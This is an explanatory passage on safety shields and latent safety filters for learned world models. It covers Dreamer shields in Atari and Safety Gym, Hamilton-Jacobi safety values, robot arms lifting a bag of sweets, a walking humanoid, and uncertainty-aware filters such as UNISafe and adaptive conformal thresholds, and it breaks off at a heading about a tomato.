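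Images make the condition harder to meet and to check. The proof for hidden states guarantees that a small divergence between latents means a small divergence between states, but only if the latent preserves everything that past images and actions reveal about the current state. Dreamer's training reduces the divergence between latents, but not necessarily to below a few millionths, especially in states the agent rarely visits. Researchers have worked out how much data a model needs to become accurate enough for some simple kinds of dynamics, such as linear ones, but not for camera images in general. The shield also relies on a learned network to recognise violations in the simulated latents. The 2024 experiments measured rewards and violations but not the divergence, so it is unknown whether the guarantee applies to any of the image-based tasks.

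Even where it applies, the guarantee covers only the next 30 steps. If every stretch of 30 steps carried the permitted 10% risk, an episode of 1,000 steps would have about a 3% chance of ending without a violation.

### Results in Atari games and Safety Gym

The larger of the two 2023 studies compared three versions of Dreamer on five Atari games, using rules from Giacobbe and colleagues' collection. One version had no safety mechanism, one had the shield, and one had a Lagrangian penalty, which subtracts an automatically adjusted number of points for violations during training. Each agent took 10 million actions.

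| Game | Violations, no safety mechanism | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no safety mechanism | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
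| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. The shielded agent still broke a rule about once every 76 actions in Enduro and about once every 900 in Kung-Fu Master. In Enduro, an older agent called Rainbow, which has no world model or safety mechanism, had fewer violations than the shielded Dreamer.

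The thirtyfold increase in the table is weak evidence that shields improve play. Each number comes from a single training run, and in the smaller 2023 study, the shield cut violations in Seaquest from 15,697 to 4,889 but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. That study used an earlier version of Dreamer and a stricter rule about surfacing. The higher scores in the table are still plausible, because in these games an agent that avoids violations often plays better too.

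In their 2024 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli moved to Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks in which safety and reward conflict. A small vehicle with a camera must reach a series of goals, and the shortest route often crosses a hazardous area. The original shield gave erratic results on these tasks. They suspect that the policy kept steering into the hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so the vehicle never took the safe route around it.

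Their remedy was to give the policy some safety information of its own. In the simplest version, training subtracts a penalty for predicted violations from the reward. Two other versions also reduce the reward for actions or simulated runs that look unsafe. This weakens one of the main advantages of shields, which is that they work with any policy. The proof still holds for any policy, but the vehicle made reliable progress only when the policy had learned to avoid most interventions.

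With the simplest remedy, the shielded agents had 9,354 violations in a million steps on the easiest task, compared with 24,996 for Dreamer with a Lagrangian penalty. Their reward per episode was also lower, at 17.3 compared with 19.2. On a larger course with more obstacles, shielding reduced violations over 1.5 million steps from 52,157 to 29,720, but it also reduced the reward by a third. These figures are averages over five training runs, which makes them more reliable than the Atari results. In runs of 10 million steps, the simplest remedy became unstable, while the other two were more stable.

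### What later work replaced

These shields simulate the policy's own behaviour after the proposed action, which can make them refuse safe actions. Suppose the vehicle in the corridor has 5 free cells ahead and speed 2, and its policy always holds its speed. Holding is safe for one more step, because the vehicle can still brake afterwards. But in the simulation the policy never brakes and the vehicle hits the wall on the third step, so the shield refuses the action. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) instead simulate the proposed action and then the backup policy, as Bastani's shield did with known dynamics. Their newer shield therefore allows the vehicle to hold its speed.

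*RECREG* also limits the risk of a whole run by dividing a total risk budget among the steps. With a budget of 5% and 1,000 steps, an even split allows 0.00005 per step. Sampling cannot measure risks this small, since by Hoeffding's formula it would take more than 700 million futures to estimate a probability to within 0.00005 with 95% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli find an even split too conservative in most cases and prefer to carry unused risk over to later steps. Their proofs cover small, finite environments, and the version for images still depends on an accurate world model. This version earned more reward in Seaquest than the 2023 shield and kept the violation rate low, averaged over five runs.

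Newer shields use other world models. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) builds on LeWorldModel, which learns to predict the next latent from recorded observations and actions. An extra training term prevents the encoder from giving every image the same latent. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans whole sequences of actions in a learned latent model and adds a safety margin for the model's errors.

Other shields, called latent safety filters, learn a safety critic and a backup policy together inside the world model, as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) explains. The critic estimates whether the backup policy can still prevent failure, so the shield can check this estimate at each step instead of simulating hundreds of futures.

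## Keeping a robot arm from spilling an open bag: latent safety filters

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets spill onto the table. To prevent this with a conventional shield, engineers would need the position of every sweet and a formula for how the soft bag folds. But anyone can tell from a picture of the table whether sweets have spilled. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter that needs only such judgments.

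### The safety value

The method comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The corridor calculation did the same, but Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. It starts from a margin function l(s), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For a car, l could be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

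The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in state s and acts as well as possible. If V(s) is positive, at least one policy avoids failure forever. If V(s) is negative, *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the system as "doomed to fail despite the best efforts". The failure set contains the states with a negative margin, and the unsafe set contains the states with a negative value.

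The worst moment comes either now or later, which gives the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the system can reach in one step. Taking the minimum prevents many good moments from outweighing one accident, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards over time.

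A simplified bag has five states, and the arm can either lift or lower the closed end. Suppose the margin is the distance in centimetres between the sweets and the opening, and −1 after a spill. From state 1, lifting leads to state 2, and lowering changes nothing. From state 2, lifting leads to state 3, and lowering leads back to state 1. Once the sweets are sliding, neither action stops them. The calculation begins with the margins and applies the equation to every state in each round:

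| State | Margin | Value after round 1 | Value after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bag flat on the table | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2. Closed end raised | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Sweets sliding | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4. Sweets at the opening | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5. Sweets on the table | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In round 1, state 4 gets min(1, −1) = −1, because both actions lead to the spill. State 3 gets min(2, 1) = 1, because state 4 still had the value 1 when the round began. In round 2, state 3 gets min(2, −1) = −1. State 2 stays at min(3, 4) = 3 because the arm can still lower the bag. The values stay the same in a third round.

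Only state 5 is in the failure set, but states 3, 4 and 5 are all in the unsafe set. A shield that checks the margin would let the arm lift from state 2, because the sweets would still be 2 cm from the opening. Checking the value instead would block the lift, because it leads to a state with value −1.

### Why the equation needs a discount

For systems that move continuously, the equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. Standard solvers store the value on a grid. With 100 grid points per quantity, the grid for a car described by its position and heading has a million values, but the grid for an arm with seven joint angles has 100 trillion. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that approximates the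 value.

The equation in its plain form is awkward for this purpose because it can have several solutions. In the bag example, a table with −1 in every row also satisfies it. State 1 would then have value −1 only because the best state it leads to, which is state 1 itself, has value −1. A calculation that starts from the margins avoids this false solution, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values. The remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

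V(s) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

This version has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point, but a danger counts for less the further away it is. With γ = 0.9, state 4 gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and state 3 gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. If the slide took longer, with two earlier states at margins of 3 and 4 cm, their values would be about −0.17 and +0.25, so the shield would treat a bag four steps from an unavoidable spill as safe. Designers therefore choose a γ close to 1. With γ = 0.995, state 3 gets about −0.98, close to the exact value.

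### Moving the calculation into a world model

For the real bag, the state, the dynamics and the margin function are all unknown. A world model replaces the first two, with the latent z as the state and the model's forecasts as the dynamics. The margin function becomes a classifier. People mark the recorded images in which a failure is visible, and a small neural network learns to give safe latents a positive score and failed ones a negative score. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

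- over the safe images, the average of max(0, δ − l(z));
- over the failed images, the average of max(0, δ + l(z)).

The constant δ keeps the scores away from zero. With δ = 0.75, a safe image with a score of 0.9 adds nothing to the loss, and one with a score of 0.5 adds 0.25. A failed image that wrongly gets a score of 0.2 adds 0.95.

The critic and the backup policy then learn from futures simulated in the world model. Each simulated run starts from the latent of a recorded image, because an arbitrary list of numbers might not match anything a camera could record. In the simulated car experiment, each run stopped after 25 steps to limit how far the forecasts could drift from the data. At every step, the classifier supplies the margin. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the right-hand side of the discounted equation and adjusts the backup policy towards the actions that the critic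 rates highest. The robot doesn't have to spill anything for this training, but the recordings must already contain spills.

While the robot is working, the filter repeats four steps:

1. The encoder turns the latest camera images into a latent.
2. The world model predicts the next latent for the proposed action.
3. The critic estimates the safety value of the predicted latent.
4. If the value is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over for that step.

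In theory, ε can be zero, but Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy set it to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for numerical errors and delays.

The value is calculated on the assumption that the backup policy takes over next, so it doesn't depend on which policy proposed the action. The same filter can therefore screen actions from a neural network or from a person with a remote control.

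### A simulated car with a known answer

In the first experiment, a car moves across a square area at constant speed and has to avoid an obstacle by steering. Its state consists of only two coordinates and a heading, so a grid-based solver could compute the true safety value. The world model learned from 2,000 recorded runs with random steering, with a 128-by-128-pixel image and the heading recorded at each step. For comparison, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a second filter with the same reinforcement learning tools but gave it the true state, dynamics and margin.

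They scored both filters with F1, which equals 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with each kind of mistake. The latent filter scored 0.984 and the filter given the true state scored 0.987. The latent filter was slightly more conservative. It wrongly called 0.3% of all states safe, compared with 1.1% for the other filter, and wrongly called 2.1% unsafe, compared with 0.8%.

A second test measured the backup policies by starting the car in 250 states from which the exact solution could avoid the obstacle. The latent backup policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, and the policy trained on the true state did so in 246. The policy trained on the true state used no world model, so its four failures had another cause. Both policies learned with the same tools, so the world model probably accounts for the latent policy's six additional failures. Both kinds of error were small in this simple problem,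 which the recorded runs covered well.

### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but knocking one over counted as a failure.

The policy was trained with DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent, with a reward for lifting and a penalty for fallen blocks. The filter used the same world model. One recorded sequence of 28 steps shows the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set. The critic's value became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at the last step, when they had fallen over.

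Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy also tested SQRL, a method from constrained reinforcement learning, with the same world model and classifier. Its critic estimates the risk of a future violation, with distant violations counting for less, and a backup policy takes over when that risk exceeds a limit. Each version ran from 50 random arrangements of the blocks:

| Filter | Green block lifted safely | Red block knocked over | Task unfinished |
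|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 runs to 10. The stricter SQRL filter had 11 failures, but it kept the arm from finishing the task in most runs. With only 50 runs, a difference of one failure is weak evidence that the latent filter is safer than SQRL. The much larger difference in completed tasks is the stronger argument for the latent filter.

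One run in five still ended with a fallen block. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy found that the filter sometimes allowed an unsafe action, which they attribute to wrong predictions by the world model.

### The bag of sweets

On the real arm, the filter uses DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2, an existing vision network trained on a large collection of images. DINOv2 divides each camera image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, for a total of 98,304 numbers per image. A transformer, the type of network that language models use, takes these descriptions for the last three time steps, together with the arm's position and actions, and predicts the descriptions for the next step. The filter doesn't need to generate future images, and DINOv2 stays fixed during training.

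The arm had one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene. The training data consisted of 1,300 recorded runs. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person guided it to grasp the bag without spilling, and in 150 the person lifted the bag and spilled sweets. The researchers labelled the visible spills by hand.

In the first test, a person steered the arm. When the operator gripped the closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and the sweets stayed in the bag. When the operator moved the bag from side to side with the same grip, the filter only slowed the movement. It didn't intervene when the operator gripped the bag by its open end and lifted it.

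The same filter then checked two diffusion policies, neural networks that learn from demonstrations and produce motions by starting with random ones and gradually removing the noise. One was trained on 100 careful demonstrations and the other on 100 risky ones, in which the operator lifted the bag by its closed end. Each policy ran 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it. The careful policy spilled one sweet across its 15 runs with the filter and one across its 15 runs without it, so the filter did not make it worse.

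The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for the risky policy. With 15 runs, this must mean a fall from 11 to 4. The sample is small, but if the filter had no effect, a difference this large would appear in only about 3% of repetitions of the experiment. The remaining spills were also smaller. All but one lost less than 5% of the bag's contents, whereas the policy often lost around 85% without the filter.

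The filter also worked with bags of other colours and in front of other backgrounds. The researchers suspect this is because DINOv2 had already learned strong image descriptions. The failure was always a spill, however. A new safety rule would require new labels and more training, whereas the later filter AnySafe accepts a new rule as an image while the robot is running.

### Safe according to the model

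The theory behind the safety value is exact, but the filter applies it to a learned model of the world. A positive value means that, in the world model's forecasts, the backup policy can keep the classifier's score positive. The real robot's safety depends on how accurate the forecasts, the classifier and the critic are. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore state that their method does not ensure safety in all cases.

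In another test with the simulated car, the recorded runs contained only straight driving and left turns. The filter then treated states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The missing right turns made the filter too cautious. If the recordings had instead left out a danger, such as a patch of floor where the tyres slip, the filter could have been too permissive. A successor called UNISafe adds a check for forecasts that the training data don't support.

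Some failures with the bag came from the cameras' limited view. They could not show where the sweets lay inside, and occasionally one or two fell out despite the filter. A larger spill happened when neither camera had the bag's opening in view.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes two margins a filter would need for a guarantee about the latent system to hold for the real one. The first is proportional to the largest error in the predicted latent. For example, if the safety value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between latents, and the predicted latent can be off by 0.1, the predicted value has to be at least 0.2. The second covers real situations that share a latent but differ in how safe they are. To calculate either margin, engineers need the true state, which a robot with cameras doesn't have.

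Mootz and colleagues instead set the filter's threshold by conformal calibration and measured how many safe actions it refused with different latents. In their visual navigation task, they compared latents from an unchanged world model, a world model also trained on the safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. At the same permitted miss rate, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

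### The trouble with switching

The filter described so far can only let the policy act or hand control to the backup policy, whose only aim is safety. When the risky policy grips the closed end of the bag and proposes to lift, the backup policy takes over. As soon as the value recovers, the risky policy proposes to lift again. This keeps the sweets from spilling, but the bag stays on the table. Goodall and Belardinelli suspected a similar conflict between policy and backup in their simulated driving tasks.

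A control barrier function offers a gentler way to intervene, because the filter can look for the safe action closest to the proposal. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted to use the learned safety value as the barrier. Their filter, LatentCBF, accepts an action a only if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (Q(z, b) − ε)

Here Q(z, a) is the critic's estimate of the safety value after action a in latent z, and b is the action the backup policy would choose, so the right-hand side represents the safest option available. Suppose ε is 0.05, α is 0.85 and the backup action has a value of 0.45. The backup action's surplus above ε is 0.40, and an acceptable action must keep at least 85% of that surplus, so its value must be at least 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.39.

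In principle, an exact safety value works as a control barrier function. Nakamura and colleagues found two reasons why a learned safety value often doesn't.

The first is in the classifier. It learns from yes-or-no labels, so its score jumps from clearly safe to clearly failed at the edge of the failure set and hardly changes elsewhere. The safety value takes on the same shape, so all actions seem equally safe far from the edge, and the filter can't distinguish the ones that lead towards danger until the last moment.

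To connect the two shapes, Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound on the steepest slope of the safety value, called its Lipschitz constant:

L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ · L_f) }

L_l is the steepest slope of the margin function, and L_f is the largest factor by which the dynamics can push two nearby states apart in one step. If γ · L_f is less than 1, as the proof requires, a margin function with gentle slopes guarantees a safety value with gentle slopes. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, two nearby states may move apart by no more than about 0.5% per step. Contact between a gripper and an object can easily push states apart faster than that, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that latents need not meet the condition. The bound does not prove that a steep margin function always produces a useless value, so the support for that half of the argument comes from the experiments.

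The second problem is that the critic learns from simulated runs of the backup policy, which might never grasp the bag. A filter that adjusts the task policy's actions has to compare lifts, drags and grasps, but the critic's training runs contain few of these.

### Smoother margins and mixed training

Nakamura and colleagues fix the first problem with a technique from image generation. During training, they pick random points on the lines between safe and failed latents and penalise the classifier when its slope there differs from a small target. The score then falls gradually from safe to failed, even though the labels are still only yes or no. To fix the second problem, they generate half of the simulated runs with the task policy and half with the backup policy. This makes the filter less independent than the original, because the critic now learns from the policy it will later check.

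At run time, LatentCBF draws thousands of candidate actions from both policies and picks the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. The critic rates each action directly, without a forecast of the next latent, so the filter can check 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. When DINO-WM made a forecast for each action, checking 30 candidates took 115 milliseconds, and checking 50 exceeded the graphics card's 48 gigabytes of memory. If no candidate is acceptable, the backup policy acts.

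In a simulation with a car and two round obstacles, the slope penalty reduced the largest jump in the margin between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate. The policy avoided collisions in 41% of 100 runs without a filter, in 97% with filters that lacked the smoother margin, and in all runs with every filter that had it.

In the main comparison, LatentCBF changed the steering 45% less than a switching filter that also used the smoother margin, with an average correction of 1.1 instead of 2.0. But the smoother margin made the switching filter intervene more strongly. The original kind of switching filter had an average correction of 1.5, and LatentCBF's was about 27% smaller than that.

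The results with the real bag are clearer. The policy had learned from 215 demonstrations, some with safe grasps and some with unsafe ones. The arm started from three positions, one that consistently led to unsafe grasps, one that led to safe ones and one that led to both. Each filter had 20 runs from each position:

| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
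| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the advantage of the smoother filter, LatentCBF, was that it let the arm finish the task. With the switching filter, the bag stayed on the table in runs that would otherwise have ended in a spill. From the starting position that led to unsafe grasps, the arm lifted the bag safely in 2 of 20 runs with the switching filter and in all 20 with LatentCBF. From the position that led to both safe and unsafe grasps, LatentCBF succeeded in only 8 of 20 runs, because its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations unlike the demonstrations, where the policy could not continue.

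A separate test supports the mixed training. The arm repeated a fixed diagonal lift that always caused a spill without a filter. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the bag slide along the table. When the critic had learned only from the backup policy, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of the runs.

### A walking humanoid

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, tested a latent filter on a walking robot instead of an arm. The robot was the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall. The filter checks three commands, the forward speed, the sideways speed and the turning rate, rather than controlling the robot's 29 joints. A separate controller turns the commands into steps. If the safety value of a command is too low, a backup policy supplies another one.

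The danger here is a collision, and the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 m. Li compared filters that received camera images, LiDAR data or both. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses. The filters first learned in a simulated copy of a laboratory with up to two blue bins in the robot's way. Li then moved them to the real robot and trained them further on 157 recorded walks. The real test used ten arrangements in which a blue bin stood in the robot's path:

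| Sensors | Goal reached / collision, simulation | Real robot, before further training | Real robot, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% / 49% | 0 / 10 runs | 0 / 10 runs |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 2 / 8 runs | 4 / 5 runs |
| LiDAR | 79% / 20% | 5 / 3 runs | 7 / 1 runs |
| Both | 79% / 18% | 6 / 2 runs | 8 / 1 runs |

A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a collision, so the success and collision percentages shouldn't add up to more than 100. In two rows of the simulation column they do, which makes small differences there unreliable. The camera filter's decline on the real robot is too large to dismiss for that reason. The filter had learned from rendered images, and the real ones differed enough that the robot hit the bin in eight of ten runs. The extra training reduced this to five. LiDAR readings differ less between a simulation and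 a real room, and they measure the relevant distance directly. No sensor measures a spill directly, so the bag filter has to rely on images.

Li also tested versions in which a world model predicts the next latent before the critic judges it. After the extra training, this helped the camera filter in one more run out of ten and changed neither success nor collisions for the other two filters. The world model probably added so little because the critic in this study learned from simulator data rather than from a world model's forecasts, and could already rate a command without predicting its result.

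Even the filter with both sensors let the robot come within 0.68 m of the bin on average. Training counted anything closer than 1 m as a failure, so the robot regularly entered the zone the filter was supposed to keep it out of. The wide margin prevented many of these errors from becoming collisions. The bag task has no such margin, because its labels mark a failure only once sweets have visibly spilled.

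## When the learned model predicts wrongly: a slippery road and a falling vase

A latent safety filter learns its safety value from futures simulated in a world model, so a wrong forecast can lead to a wrong safety judgment. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. No recorded run had entered the rectangle. When they simulated a run into it, the car in the forecast jumped out of the rectangle and reappeared in a safe place.

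Suppose the car is one step from the rectangle and can no longer avoid it, with a present margin of 0.3. If the forecast and the classifier are right, every action leads to a state with value −1, and the safety equation gives min(0.3, −1) = −1. If the forecast wrongly puts the car in a safe state with value 0.8, the equation gives min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.3, and the filter lets the car drive on. Earlier states take their values from later ones, so the error also spreads to states further from the rectangle.

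*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines hallucination as any world model output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality. The error can arise in the encoder, in the prediction of the next latent, or in the decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. Each stage can amplify errors from the one before. A latent safety filter doesn't use the decoder, so only errors in the encoder or the prediction can affect it.

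### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' proposed filter, checks the transition, meaning the current latent together with the proposed action. It does so because checking only whether the predicted latent resembles the training data would miss the jumping car, which reappears in an ordinary place.

Alongside the world model, they train an ensemble of five or ten small networks that each predict the next latent. The networks start from different random weights but learn from the same recordings. Where the recordings contain many similar transitions, the networks make similar predictions. Elsewhere, the training data doesn't constrain them to agree, so disagreement is a sign that the model lacks data.

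Networks can also be unsure because the outcome itself is random, and more data would not change that. Each network therefore predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, and UNISafe measures disagreement as

u = H(average of all the curves) − average of H(each curve)

Here H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two networks that predict a single number, with means d apart and the same spread σ, the formula becomes u = ln(2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))). If the means are 2 apart, u is about 0.38 when the spread is 1 but only about 0.03 when the spread is 4, because the gap is then small compared with the spread.

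A transition counts as unfamiliar if u exceeds a threshold ε, which conformal calibration sets from held-out runs. UNISafe then changes the margin function to

min{ l(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where l(z) is the classifier's score and κ is a positive constant. An unfamiliar transition gets a negative margin, just as a visible accident does. The critic and the backup policy learn from this margin, so the filter can steer away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

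In one test, the car had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its area, and all 1,000 recorded runs were safe. UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version that only checked whether the predicted latent looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, UNISafe recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

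A simulated robot arm then had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 random starting arrangements:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
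| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the original filter, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The version that treated randomness as ignorance had slightly fewer failures but left far more runs unfinished.

The hardware test was a game of Jenga, in which the arm has to pull a block from a tower and place it on top. A tower can collapse in many ways, and the 720 recorded runs included only 90 failures. UNISafe let a person steer the arm through the careful tilting and pulling the game requires, but intervened when the person moved it erratically. The original filter let such movements through, and the tower fell. Seo and colleagues also replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. Since every replay came from a failed run, this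 test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a harmless one.

### Predictors that share a mistake

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast can be wrong even when the transition looks familiar. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal built such a case. Their world model learned from 1,500 runs of a simulated car at normal speed. In the test, the car crossed a slippery zone that raised its speed to 1.5 times normal, so it travelled further in each step than the model predicted.

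UNISafe let the car hit the obstacle. The disagreement among its networks stayed below the threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside it. The networks had all learned from the same runs at normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in longer forecasts. They trained a Dreamer-style world model on four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five networks. They then compared 50-step forecasts with the simulator's results for the same actions. When a forecast started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement among the five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

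Berger and colleagues suggest that the forecasts drift towards situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree. This explanation is an observation based on two-dimensional pictures of the latents, and they say it still needs a formal account. The measured gap between disagreement and error is firmer evidence. The forecasts also overestimated rewards. If most of the recorded situations are safe, the same drift could make a shield's long forecasts too optimistic.

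UNISafe has some protection against this drift. In the experiments, disagreement was still informative about single steps. The safety value is set by the worst margin along a simulated run, so one flagged step can lower it even if later steps look familiar. This doesn't help in the slippery zone, where no step raises the disagreement.

### Adjusting the threshold during a run

The next camera image shows what an action really did, so a shield can compare each prediction with the outcome and become more cautious after mistakes. Adaptive conformal inference does this with a list of past errors and a limit that the next error should stay below. If the method aims for 20% misses, it starts with a limit that covers 80% of the errors on the list. After each step, it updates the level of misses it allows:

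new level = old level + λ · (target − miss)

The term "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05, a miss lowers the level from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, and a hit raises it to 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.21. With 99 errors on the list, the limit moves from the 80th smallest error to the 84th after a miss, or to the 79th after a hit.

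A miss moves the level four times as far as a hit, so the level stays steady on average only if one step in five is a miss. With these settings, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. Unlike ordinary conformal calibration, the method doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to the threshold of a latent safety filter. Its method, ACoFi, records the critic's estimate Q for the action taken. One step later, it computes a second estimate R from the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation, using the latent from the new image. The error is max(Q − R, 0), so it is positive only when the first estimate was too optimistic. Larger errors raise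 the safety value that the filter requires of the next action.

In a navigation task with fixed and movable obstacles, a car using a filter with a fixed threshold spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value. ACoFi reduced this to 20 at its strictest setting. The car reached 0.80 goals per run with ACoFi and 1.16 with the fixed threshold, compared with 5.92 without a filter. Huriot and colleagues used the learned safety value to count unsafe steps, so these counts don't measure how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

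With ACoFi, the car also crashed in the slippery zone. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both Q and R depend on a critic that learned from the wrong world model. Suppose the critic gives an action a value of 0.50. The car slides further than expected, but the critic rates the new situation as slightly safer, so R is 0.55. The error is max(0.50 − 0.55, 0) = 0, and the threshold doesn't rise. ACoFi checks whether the critic's estimates are consistent with each other, which they can be even when the car is approaching an obstacle too fast.

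### Measuring the forecast error directly

Cao and Bansal apply adaptive conformal inference to the world model itself. At each step, their filter measures the distance between the latent that the model predicted and the latent that the encoder computes from the new image. It then judges the next action as follows:

1. It adds the latest distance to the list of errors and updates the limit.
2. The world model predicts the next latent for the proposed action.
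3. The filter draws a ball around this prediction, with the limit as its radius.
4. It searches the ball for the latent with the lowest safety value.
5. If this worst value is above the threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.15. While the forecasts are accurate, the ball around that latent is small and the lowest safety value in it might be 0.30, so the filter allows the action. After several wrong forecasts, the ball is larger and its lowest value might be 0.10, so the backup policy takes over.

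The radius also has an upper limit, because latents far from the prediction may not match any real situation. Cao and Bansal set this limit from held-out runs and use it as the starting radius, so the filter is most cautious before it has collected any errors. The forecast error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The worst value fell, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

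#### The vase

In the next test, a simulated arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which had failed. Even so, the original latent filter sometimes intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. In one such situation, Cao and Bansal decoded the worst latent in the ball into an image, which showed the vase toppling. The pessimistic filter pulled the arm back, and the arm then put the globe on the shelf.

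With no deliberate changes to the task, the pessimistic filter had the fewest failures of the four filters and a similar success rate. Cao and Bansal then made the forecasts worse by changing the model's time step or delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Under these conditions, the pessimistic filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original filter and ACoFi.

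UNISafe had even fewer failures under the changed conditions, but it left many runs unfinished. The arm task involves more varied contacts than the car task, and Cao and Bansal suspect this makes the ensemble disagree more often. UNISafe treats each disagreement as a failure to avoid, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. The pessimistic filter doesn't forbid unfamiliar situations, so it can return control once the worst value has recovered.

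Its unfinished runs also increased, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished run leaves the vase intact and lets the robot try again. By that standard, UNISafe was the safest filter in this test, and the pessimistic filter was more useful.

#### The tomato

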